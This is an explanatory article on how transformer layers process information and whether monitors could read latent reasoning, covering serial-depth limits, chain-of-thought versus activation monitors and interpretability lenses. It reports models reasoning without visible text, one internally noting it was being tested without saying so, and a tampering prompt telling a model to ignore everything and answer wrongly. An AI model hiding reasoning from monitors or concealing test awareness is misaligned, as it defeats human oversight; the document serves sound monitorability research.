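# Do language models reason in layer-by-layer steps that a monitor could read?

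## The layers of a language model and the question about them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and other large models also have dozens.

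Engineers know exactly what arithmetic each layer of a language model carries out, because they specified it. What the layers accomplish with that arithmetic after training is much less clear, and researchers hold two views. In one, every layer slightly improves an existing guess. In the other, the layers do different jobs, and some need the results of earlier ones. The difference matters to anyone who supervises a model, because the model may form something on the way to its answer, such as a plan or a falsehood it is about to tell, without ever writing it down. It then exists only as numbers passed between layers, and the chance of finding it there depends on what the layers are doing.

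### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Much of the terminology for describing their insides comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. For each token in its fixed vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. These vectors have a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At every position in the text, the model keeps a vector of the same length, which starts as the embedding of the token there and changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

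A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and then a feed-forward network. Each sublayer "reads" the residual stream, which means only that it multiplies the vector by a matrix. It then computes something from the product and "writes" to the stream by multiplying the result by another matrix and adding the output to the stream. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another.

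After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the final vector, LN rescales it and W_U is the unembedding. The model then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

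Without any layers, a language model would pass the embedding straight to the unembedding and could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, so that "Obama" is likely after "Barack". Anything more has to come from the layers.

In symbols, with h(l) for the residual stream after l layers, each layer performs the update

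h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)),

where F stands for the two sublayers together and differs from layer to layer. Write a(1), a(2) and so on for what each layer adds, and the final vector of a model with L layers is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + a(2) + … + a(L).

The final state is thus the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution. These contributions need not be independent, since each layer computes its own from a vector that already contains the earlier ones.

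An example is a toy model with two layers, three numbers per vector and a vocabulary of two words, without attention or the rescaling. Suppose the embedding is (2, 1, 0). The unembedding takes the first number as the score for "tea" and the second as the score for "coffee", and ignores the third.

The first layer adds the first two numbers and writes the total into the third place, so a(1) = (0, 0, 3) and the stream becomes (2, 1, 3). The second layer reads the number in the third place, adds it to the second place, and subtracts it from the third. So a(2) = (0, 3, −3), and the stream ends as (2, 4, 0).

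| Point in the forward pass | Residual stream | Score for "tea" | Score for "coffee" | Probability of "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| After layer 1 | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| After layer 2 | (2, 4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 88% |

The answer depends on the first layer, even though applying the unembedding after that layer shows "coffee" still at 27%. Without the first layer, the third place would be zero, the second layer would add nothing, and the answer would stay "tea". The 3 itself is gone by the end. The sum alone can't distinguish this model from one whose second layer always adds (0, 3, −3). That model would produce the same final vector from the same three terms, but its first layer would not affect the answer.

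Real models do seem to erase information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what other layers wrote by reading it and adding its negative. They suspect this happens because the stream is crowded. A single feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have 100 times more neurons than there are dimensions to carry their results. Unlike the third place in the toy's vector, no single place in a real model's vector has a meaning of its own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. If anything in the vector carries meaning, it is a direction in the space, which is a particular mixture of all the numbers, and researchers aren't given a list of these directions.

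Some recent models have several residual streams instead of one. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel streams at each position and learned weights that mix them from layer to layer. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this kind of design, most existing methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Results about ordinary transformers may need to be redone for these models.

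### Up the layers and across the text

Information in a transformer moves up from each layer to the next at each position in the text, and attention also moves it across from earlier positions to later ones.

An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called the query and compares it with vectors called keys, one from that position and one from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because the head computes the weights separately from the values, it can copy quite different things from the same position.

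Inside the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and much of the later argument depends on this restriction. Attention in a given layer works on the streams as they stand when they enter that layer. A result that layer 30 writes at one position is therefore available to layer 31 and every layer above it, at that position and all later ones, but not to layer 20 at any position.

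Suppose a 60-layer model is writing a detective story and, at the end of the first paragraph, layer 30 writes something amounting to "the gardener did it" into the stream. Two hundred tokens later, attention in layer 31 can still retrieve that result and shift the choice of words towards the gardener, even if the model never wrote the result down or computed it again. A plan can therefore persist over a long stretch of text although each forward pass is short. But the number of layers limits unwritten reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If layer 40 computes a conclusion from the gardener's guilt, only layers 41 to 60 can use that conclusion, however many tokens go by. It can reach the lower layers only through a token the model writes, which enters the next forward pass as an embedding.

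*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), calculates upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of them, that a model can carry out between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 in the one with 27 billion, so the bound grows 2.6 times when the parameters grow 27 times. Text length has little effect on it. In the largest model the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 operations. These bounds apply only to operations done in sequence, and a transformer can do far more in parallel, at many positions and in many heads at once.

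Brown-Cohen and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to examine this limit. Under conjectures that most of the field believes, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow solution, meaning one with few sequential steps, however much work runs in parallel. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, which involves choosing a series of moves whose results depend partly on chance. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. However, the result concerns problems that grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out plans of three or four steps, which would be enough for many of the deceptions that worry people.

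### The question in two parts

The first part of the question is whether the layers refine one estimate or compute different things, some of which depend on others. The update equation fits both answers, and researchers who start from it describe it in different terms. Lombardo and colleagues write that the additive structure lets information be "preserved and incrementally refined across depth". Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel, through which one layer can send particular information to another by storing it in a part of the space that the layers between them leave unchanged. Both descriptions are accurate for addition, so deciding between them takes experiments on trained models.

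The second part of the question is whether a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks the model for signs of trouble, can read what the layers do. This needs separate evidence, because how the layers work does not by itself determine whether a monitor can read them. A model that kept improving a single guess at the next word could still encode that guess in directions that the unembedding does not pick up until the last few layers. Conversely, if the layers did different things, one might write an intermediate result in a form close enough to ordinary words that a suitable method could list them. *Lenses*, the tools for reading predictions out of the middle of a network, are meant to do this.

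### Text monitors and activation monitors

Most monitoring today does not use the layers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes the usual arrangement, in which one language model checks another's actions, chain of thought or both. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This kind of monitor is called a text monitor, and it has access only to what the model writes and does. In the tests of *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that had access to actions alone.

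Researchers expected monitoring a model's written reasoning to work in large part because the forward pass has a fixed depth. If a hard task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, some of the reasoning has to pass through written tokens, where a monitor can see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which has signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, recommended investing in such monitoring on this basis, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

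In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the ceiling on serial depth has risen slowly over recent years in models with published weights. It mostly follows the number of layers, although designs that feed vectors back to the bottom of the stack could raise it a great deal. For models whose weights are secret, the only evidence is what their developers say. Outside safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, a dispute that Constantin (2026) covered in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then stated that the computational depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which still allows for a doubling.

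Models now do more latent reasoning beneath the ceiling, meaning reasoning that stays in the network's activations (the numbers it computes during a forward pass) and never becomes text. In AISI's tests, Astra solved competition problems with no written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen the same tendency in its own Claude Mythos 5.2. Latent reasoning doesn't require an unusual architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the ability to reason without writing rose simply as the underlying models became better at predicting text. The company expects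 its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent, a conclusion that is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter the company's products.

An activation monitor inspects the activations in a model's layers, whereas a text monitor has access only to the words. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a statement is a lie. More ambitious tools try to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to turn an activation into an English description and back. They used the pair in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but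 its output did not mention this.

Activation monitors have limitations that text monitors don't. Running one requires access to the model's internals, which for the strongest models only the developer and those it authorizes have. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, and training it requires examples of that property. The monitor also has to read the right positions and layers, because a result may appear at one position but not the next, or last for only a few layers. In the two-layer toy model, a monitor that read the stream only at the end would have missed the 3, which had been replaced by a zero by then.

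## What refinement, composition and stages each claim

Two small machines can compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 in different ways. Both resemble a transformer in that every layer adds something to a running total, which starts at zero.

The refining machine has four layers, and each adds half the remaining distance between the running number and 49. The number goes to 24.5, 36.75, 42.875 and 45.94. The layers all do the same thing, so their order makes no difference, and the machine still reaches 42.875 if any one of them is missing.

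The composing machine has three layers. The first adds 4 and 17, the second doubles the result, and the third adds 7, giving 21, 42 and 49 in turn. Without the first layer, the second doubles zero and the machine ends at 7. Swapping the second and third layers makes it end at 56.

Researchers who say that a language model refines an estimate usually have something like the refining machine in mind. But that machine combines three properties, and a network can have one of them without the others:

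- Each update moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimizes. The name for this here is *descent*.
- All layers write in one format, so a single readout works at every layer. This is a *common format*.
- Neighbouring layers do nearly the same operation, so one could exchange them or leave one out. This is *interchangeability*.

### Refinement in image networks

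The idea of refinement comes from research on image recognition. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, were among the first designs to make networks with a hundred or more layers trainable, and they used the update h + F(h) that transformers later adopted. The usual view at the time was that each layer of a deep network builds a more abstract representation from the previous one. If so, removing a layer should ruin the representations in every layer above it.

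Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, collected findings that did not fit the existing view of layers. Removing any layer from a conventional 15-layer network raised its error to about 90%, chance level for ten classes. Removing one from a residual network did little harm, and shuffling the layers of a 110-layer residual network raised the error only gradually. They proposed that a group of successive layers works on a single set of features. The first layer estimates the features roughly, and the others improve the estimate.

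Greff and colleagues write a_k for a feature's value after layer k and A for the value that a group of layers is estimating. If each layer in the group refines that estimate, a_k − A should average zero over all inputs at every layer. They tested this with 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. The average alone is weak evidence, because it would also be zero if a feature stayed at its mean value for every image. The shrinking spread is better evidence that the estimate improves.

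Refinement is mainly a claim about the format of representations, since it requires a feature to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Greff and colleagues expected this to make layers somewhat interchangeable, but acknowledged that a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements.

The argument for descent came a year later, from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. It starts from a standard approximation. If a layer adds a small vector F to the state h, the loss L changes by roughly the dot product of F with the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

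L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h).

Applying this to the last layer, then to the layer before it, and so on down to layer i gives

L(h(L)) ≈ L(h(i)) + the sum of F_j · ∇L(h(j)) over the layers j from i upwards.

Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do that is to make each dot product on the right negative. A dot product is negative when the layer's update points more against the gradient than along it, so training pushes every layer towards taking a step downhill.

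The approximation is accurate only for small steps. If the loss in the refining machine is half the squared distance to 49, the formula predicts that the step from 36.75 to 42.875 lowers the loss by 75.0, but the actual fall is 56.3. For a step a fifth as long, it predicts 15.0 and the actual fall is 14.3. In some of the image networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured, the first layers changed the state by up to twice its own length, so the argument hardly applies to them. Removing those layers was also catastrophic. The higher layers made small changes that pointed against the gradient, and removing one of them had little effect. The researchers concluded that the lower layers built new representations and the higher ones refined them.

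### One property without the others

In this derivation, L(h) at a middle layer is the loss from reading that layer directly with the network's final classifier. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) state this explicitly in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, which repeats the argument for transformers and also finds that their updates tend to point against the gradient. The derivation therefore relies on the final classifier making sense at every layer, and tests of descent often do the same. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL complete English idioms and applied its final classifier after each of its 48 layers. The typical loss on the correct word fell at almost every layer. This is good evidence for descent in GPT-2 XL, and it also suggests that the layers share a roughly common format,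 since the classifier would otherwise have produced nonsense. But the method can't detect anything a layer writes in another format.

In several other models, Belrose and colleagues found that the final readout produced nonsense until late in the network. The directions that encode features drift from layer to layer, so the researchers trained a separate translator for each layer, a matrix and a constant vector that convert the layer's state into the last layer's format. The translated predictions improved steadily with depth. An estimate can therefore improve at every layer while its format changes. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) reports the same for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Early layers supported good predictions when each had its own decoder, but not with the model's original decoder.

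Descent doesn't make layers interchangeable either. Jastrzębski and colleagues wrote that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time, and their higher layers seemed similar enough to try it. When they trained networks whose higher layers shared one set of weights, performance got worse, and they recovered it only by giving each repetition its own normalization. Similarly, in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers in the language model Gemma 2 2B three times instead of once, and accuracy fell whichever block they chose. They got modest gains after averaging the repeated states with earlier ones, which they count as evidence for refinement. That evidence is fairly weak, because a layer that could replace its neighbour shouldn't need the averaging.

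### What the plus sign leaves open

We can write any function G as h + F(h) by setting F(h) = G(h) − h, so a layer that only adds to the state h may look like it is refining h when it is replacing it. For example, the composing machine's layer that replaces 21 with 42 does so by adding 21.

The residual form influences what training is likely to find. Greff and colleagues point out that to replace a feature, a residual layer has to learn the negative of its own input, which should be at least as hard as learning to copy it. So a layer's output tends to stay close to its input, though how close has to be measured in each model.

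John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that being a sum of contributions isn't what makes the residual stream special. People often call the stream linear because it is a sum, and take this as a reason to trust methods that read or edit it at any layer. Hewitt agrees that every contribution has weight 1 in the sum. But the state of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest.

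But the terms depend on each other. If someone adds a vector v to the stream after layer 10, the contributions of all the higher layers change non-linearly, so the final state is not the old one plus v. Even in the two simple machines, the effect of an edit depends on the layers that follow. Adding 1 after the first layer raises the composing machine's answer by 2 and the refining machine's by only 1/8.

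Hewitt's note concludes that nothing in the architecture guarantees that reading a middle layer through the final unembedding gives the word the model will eventually predict. Such methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that suit these methods, but the case for them has to come from experimental results.

### Measuring whether one layer needs another

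Composition means that a later layer needs a result from an earlier one as its input. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give an exact measure of the dependence. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds when its input is h. For a later layer j, they compute

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h),

which is the update of layer j with layer i in place, minus the update it would make without layer i. If the difference is zero, the two layers merely stand one after the other. For three or more layers, they take the result of running all of them and subtract everything that smaller groups of the same layers can explain. They then divide the length of what remains by the length of the last layer's actual update.

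In Pythia-410M, a small open model, training raised the score for pairs of neighbouring layers from 0.35 to 0.62 and the score for groups of six from 0.02 to 0.98. Scores rose for every group size in all seven models that Kim and Lim tested. They contrast this with the possibility that layers are "nearly independent refinements", and the increase does count against independence.

It doesn't count against refinement in general, as the two machines show. In the composing machine, the second layer adds 21 when the first is present and nothing when it is absent. The difference equals the whole update, so the score is 1. In the refining machine, the second layer adds 12.25 when the first is present and 24.5 when it is absent. The difference again equals the actual update, so the score is also 1. For three layers, the refining machine still scores 1, but the composing machine scores 0 because its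 last layer adds 7 whatever happened before. By this measure, the refining machine is more interdependent.

The score doesn't capture the direction of the change. In the refining machine, an earlier layer leaves the next layer less to do, while in the composing machine it gives the next layer something to work on. In another experiment, which is more sensitive to this difference, Kim and Lim subtracted from the stream the part of a layer's update that exists only because of the earlier layer, then let the model run on. Doing this to the first two layers of the refining machine would help it, because each would contribute its full 24.5 and the machine would end at 49. The composing machine would end at 28. In the seven real models, the subtraction for pairs of layers multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 2.3 and 218. A random vector of the same length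 did less damage in every model. These results look more like the composing machine than the refining one, but the comparison is only suggestive because a trained network differs from both in many ways.

Changing the running number partway through distinguishes the two machines more clearly. If it is overwritten with 30 after the first layer, the composing machine doubles 30, adds 7 and answers 67, which is the right answer to a different sum. The refining machine continues towards 49 and ends at 46.6, slightly closer than it would have come without the change. The composing machine's 21 is a separate quantity that later steps use to work out the answer, while the refining machine's 24.5 is only a poor estimate of the answer itself.

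Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use a stricter definition of composition, in which the model breaks a problem into sub-problems, solves them and combines the solutions. If models did this, later steps should happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more of the network. They looked for this in Llama and Qwen models and found no sign of it. Their result is compatible with the rising scores in Pythia, because layers can depend on each other without working through a problem step by step.

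### Where the correction comes from

The refining machine has an unfair advantage because its layers already contain the answer, 49. Each layer adds (49 − h)/2, so whoever builds it must do the sum first.

The gradient in the derivation depends on the correct next token, which is available in training but not when the model is answering a question. A layer can therefore only move the state in a direction that training has made likely to reduce the loss, given the information it gets from the residual stream and attention. Any improvement in an estimate must come from that information or from what the model learned in training.

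A layer's clue about the answer can come from memory, if the same sum occurred often in the training data. It can also come from a feature of the problem that the layer can work out without the other steps. For example, "× 2 + 7" alone implies that the answer is odd, so a layer could shift probability away from every even number even if no layer had computed 21. Many layers that each added a clue like this would refine an estimate but compose very little.

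The remaining source is composition in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output, like the third place in the tea-and-coffee model. Some layers could compute 21 and then 42 there, and others could use those results to move the visible estimate from "some two-digit number" to 49. Anyone who followed only the model's best guess would see smooth refinement and miss both intermediate results. The guess at each layer is evidence of how the estimate changes, but not of how the model obtained the information behind the change.

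A machine that only composes can look as if it is refining. The composing machine's number moves closer to 49 at every step, so it passes the test for descent, but this is partly due to the choice of sum. For (4 + 17) × 2 − 30 = 12, the same kind of machine would go to 21, 42 and 12, and its second step would take it further from the answer.

### Stages and mixtures

A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that do one kind of work, different from that of the runs before and after it. Greff and colleagues used the word for groups of layers in an image network, separated at the points where the designers had changed the size of the state. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so researchers have to infer any borders from the model's behaviour.

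Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed four stages of processing in language models, which Balef and colleagues summarize. Early layers join tokens into larger units, middle layers compute features of the things mentioned, later layers combine predictions, and the last layers sharpen the output by suppressing irrelevant information.

A claim about stages doesn't specify what happens inside each one. Layers could refine within a stage while the next stage needs the finished result, which is close to what Greff and colleagues proposed for images. Early layers could also mostly compose while later ones mostly refine. Csordás and colleagues describe something like this in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the direction of each layer's update with the direction of the stream, and took a positive match to mean that the layer strengthens existing features, a negative one that it erases them, and zero that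 it writes something new. Layers in much of the first half of the network mainly erased features, and around the middle the updates switched to strengthening them. Skipping a layer in the second half also had little influence on later layers' computations, though it did affect the output. They caution that this interpretation may not fully hold where many features share the same space, and that it would misclassify a layer that erases and writes at once.

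Layers can also be interchangeable and still compose. If three layers each double a running number, reordering them doesn't change the answer, but each one doubles the result of the one before, so removing one halves the answer. A model may therefore tolerate having its layers reordered but not having one removed.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) adds a further possibility, ensemble averaging, in which each layer would make a rough estimate of 49 independently and the errors would partly cancel. The paper compares this with composition and with smooth refinement, where the state follows a continuous path in small steps. Under composition, the state should stop changing early for simple inputs, and deeper models should repeat the early layers of shallower ones and then add new computation. In the other two cases, a deeper model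 should take smaller steps. Neighbouring steps should point in similar directions if the path is smooth, and in unrelated directions if the layers average.

In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotated the hidden state by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and updates from neighbouring layers were largely unrelated. Across the Pythia family, deeper models made smaller updates per layer, roughly in inverse proportion to their depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers perform averaging, but that the first and last layers do something else, so no single account covers the whole model. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) likewise treats composition and averaging as complementary.

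Pythia-410M is also one of the models in which Kim and Lim found that layers come to depend on each other. The two results are compatible because layers can take small, unrelated steps and still depend on each other. If the composing machine stored 21 and 42 in different places, its updates would point in unrelated directions, but the second would still depend on the first. Averaging in the strict sense requires a layer's update to stay the same when an earlier layer is missing. The angles between updates can't establish this.

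The claims predict different results in the three main kinds of experiment: applying a readout to a middle layer, removing or exchanging layers, and swapping one encoded value for another.

| Claim | Readout at a middle layer | Removing or exchanging layers | Swapping an encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Loss falls at each layer, if the readout suits that layer's format | Removing a layer costs about as much as its own step had gained | The answer partly recovers, if updates still point downhill from the altered state |
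| Common format | One unembedding gives sensible results at every layer | The next layer can still use its input, so damage is limited | A vector taken from one layer also works at others |
| Interchangeability | Each layer changes the readout in the same way | Exchanging layers has little effect, and it hardly matters which one is missing | No prediction without knowing the shared operation |
| Averaging | Errors shrink as guesses accumulate | Removing a layer costs little and leaves the other updates unchanged | Later updates stay the same |
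| Composition | Intermediate results may appear if their format allows it, and the answer may appear only after the last step | Losing an early step ruins the steps that need it | The answer changes to fit the new value, as 30 in place of 21 gives 67 |
| Stages | The kind of content changes at the borders | Exchanges across a border do more harm than exchanges within a stage | The swap works only between the layer that writes the value and the last one that uses it |

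## Reading a prediction out of every layer

Much of the evidence about a language model's middle layers comes from lenses, which turn the residual vector at a given layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The three lenses researchers mainly use differ in what they do to the vector before applying the unembedding. This difference alone can make the same forward pass look like refinement through one lens and composition through another.

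### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a blog post in 2020. It treats the vector at a middle layer as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l)).

Here h_l is the residual vector after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. The final vector is h_l plus whatever the later layers add, so the formula treats those additions as zero. Belrose and colleagues recount that nostalgebraist found GPT-2's predictions moved towards the final answer at nearly every layer.

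In 2022 Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to a model's weights instead of its activations. The output of a feed-forward sublayer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, and many of these vectors favoured a group of related words. This suggested that each layer raises the scores of certain words until one word has the highest score. But the weights in the sum depend on what is already in the residual stream. A layer may raise the score of "eight" only because an earlier layer wrote something meaning "spider", so the finding is also compatible with composition.

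The logit lens works badly on many models released after GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next token. The lens is also biased, giving some words too much probability on average and others too little. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

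This bias is a problem if we treat the sequence of predictions as an estimate being revised. A sensible estimate changes when new information arrives, in a direction nobody can predict beforehand. If the logit lens consistently underrates a word at layer 20 across texts, we can predict that the word's probability will rise by the last layer. That part of the change comes from the lens and is not evidence about what the model has computed.

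### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a translator, a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)).

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators and left the model unchanged. Training minimized the difference between the translators' predictions and the model's final distribution, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The translators were therefore trained to match the model's prediction even where it was wrong. Their predictions were far less biased than the logit lens's, and closer to the model's output at every depth.

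A trained readout might pick up information that the model never uses. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output when they replaced the part of the vector along each direction with its average value. Each new direction had to be at right angles to those already found. They then made the same replacements inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. So the lens relies on information that affects the model's output, though the model may use that information differently, for example as an input to a later calculation.

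### Converging predictions and downhill steps

Tuned-lens predictions improve steadily with depth in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. In Pythia 12B, questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers to answer. Prediction depth was positively correlated with how late in training the model settled on its answer in all 11 tasks for which they give results, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66.

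Brothers and colleagues proposed that the speed of convergence reflects the model's uncertainty. In their test on 330 idioms, the curves for right and wrong completions separated. But the result they emphasize, an AUC of 0.92 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for telling right completions from wrong ones, uses only the probability that GPT-2 XL's last layer gave to the word it chose. That probability was typically around 65% for right answers and 15% for wrong ones, and it is available from the output without looking at the middle layers. The study shows that GPT-2 XL is less confident when it is wrong, but it adds little evidence that the layers refine a guess.

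More direct evidence for refinement comes from the gradient. Belrose and colleagues measured the angle between each layer's update and the gradient of the loss in Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. At all 32 layers, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine of the angle would be −1 if the update pointed exactly opposite the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest, but it never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is small, but the vectors they compared have 8.4 million numbers each, and two random vectors of that length would almost never have a cosine beyond 0.001, so the alignment is certainly real.

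It also leaves most of each update unexplained. The squared cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient, so a cosine of 0.05 means a share of 0.25%. The other 99.75% lies in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect the loss. Some of it could be noise, and some could be intermediate results for later layers, like the 3 that the first layer of the tea-and-coffee model writes into a place the unembedding doesn't use.

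The derivation of descent also gives a reason to expect some alignment in any trained network. If the steps are small and the model's final prediction is better than the one from its embedding alone, the dot products must be negative on average, whatever the layers are doing. In Pythia 6.9B, they are negative at nearly every layer and for nearly every input. This is informative because a model could have used ten layers for preparation and made all its progress in the eleventh. But Pythia's layers could each improve the visible estimate a little while most of their computation does something else.

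### What a trained readout can show

The tuned lens's steady improvement across layers is weaker evidence than it looks that each layer revises an earlier guess. An image classifier might detect edges in its first layers, then eyes, then faces. A decoder trained on each layer would classify images more accurately from eyes than from edges, and more accurately still from faces, even though no layer had revised an earlier layer's guess. Any network whose features become more useful with depth will show the same improvement.

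A decoder as powerful as the rest of the network, with access to every token position, could recover the model's output perfectly from any layer, even the bottom one, because the model itself computes that output from the token embeddings. The tuned lens can't do this because it applies only one matrix at one position. Its curve therefore tracks how much of the answer a single matrix can extract from that position at each layer.

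In the tea-and-coffee model, the two layers turn a vector (x, y, z) into one with a score of x for "tea" and x + 2y + z for "coffee". A translator can learn this formula, so a tuned lens on the embedding (2, 1, 0) would give scores of 2 and 4 and put "coffee" at 88%. The lens would be computing the sum itself, before either of the model's layers has run.

If layers refine a prediction in a common format, a translator trained for one layer should also work at the others. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 12B by applying each translator to every other layer and measuring the increase in loss. The increases were small between neighbouring layers and grew with distance. They tended to be larger where the statistics of the residual stream were less similar (rank correlation −0.78 between the increase in loss and similarity). Belrose and colleagues call the losses "quite low", and the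 small increases between neighbours suggest that the format changes slowly. But the larger increases between distant layers count against a single format shared across the whole network, and the final layer in particular often differs sharply from those before it.

Trajectories through the tuned lens can be useful even if they don't show a model revising its answer from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. An anomaly detector trained only on normal trajectories identified the tampered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the raw vector at one middle layer was, also scored perfectly on those five, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the other four. A monitor may therefore be able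 to detect an anomaly without decoding a prediction.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to a vector would change the output, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow a given vector.

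To fit the lens for layer l, one runs a text through the model and works out how a tiny change to each number in the residual vector at position t would affect each number in the final vector, both at t and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over t, t′ ≥ t and texts.

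They then used this one matrix in place of all the layers above l:

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the result is the logit lens. Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, a row of the matrix W_U J_l, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. Adding a little of that vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to write the token now or later. Because later positions count, a concept that the model might mention three sentences on can appear in the J-lens even if it would make no sense as the next word.

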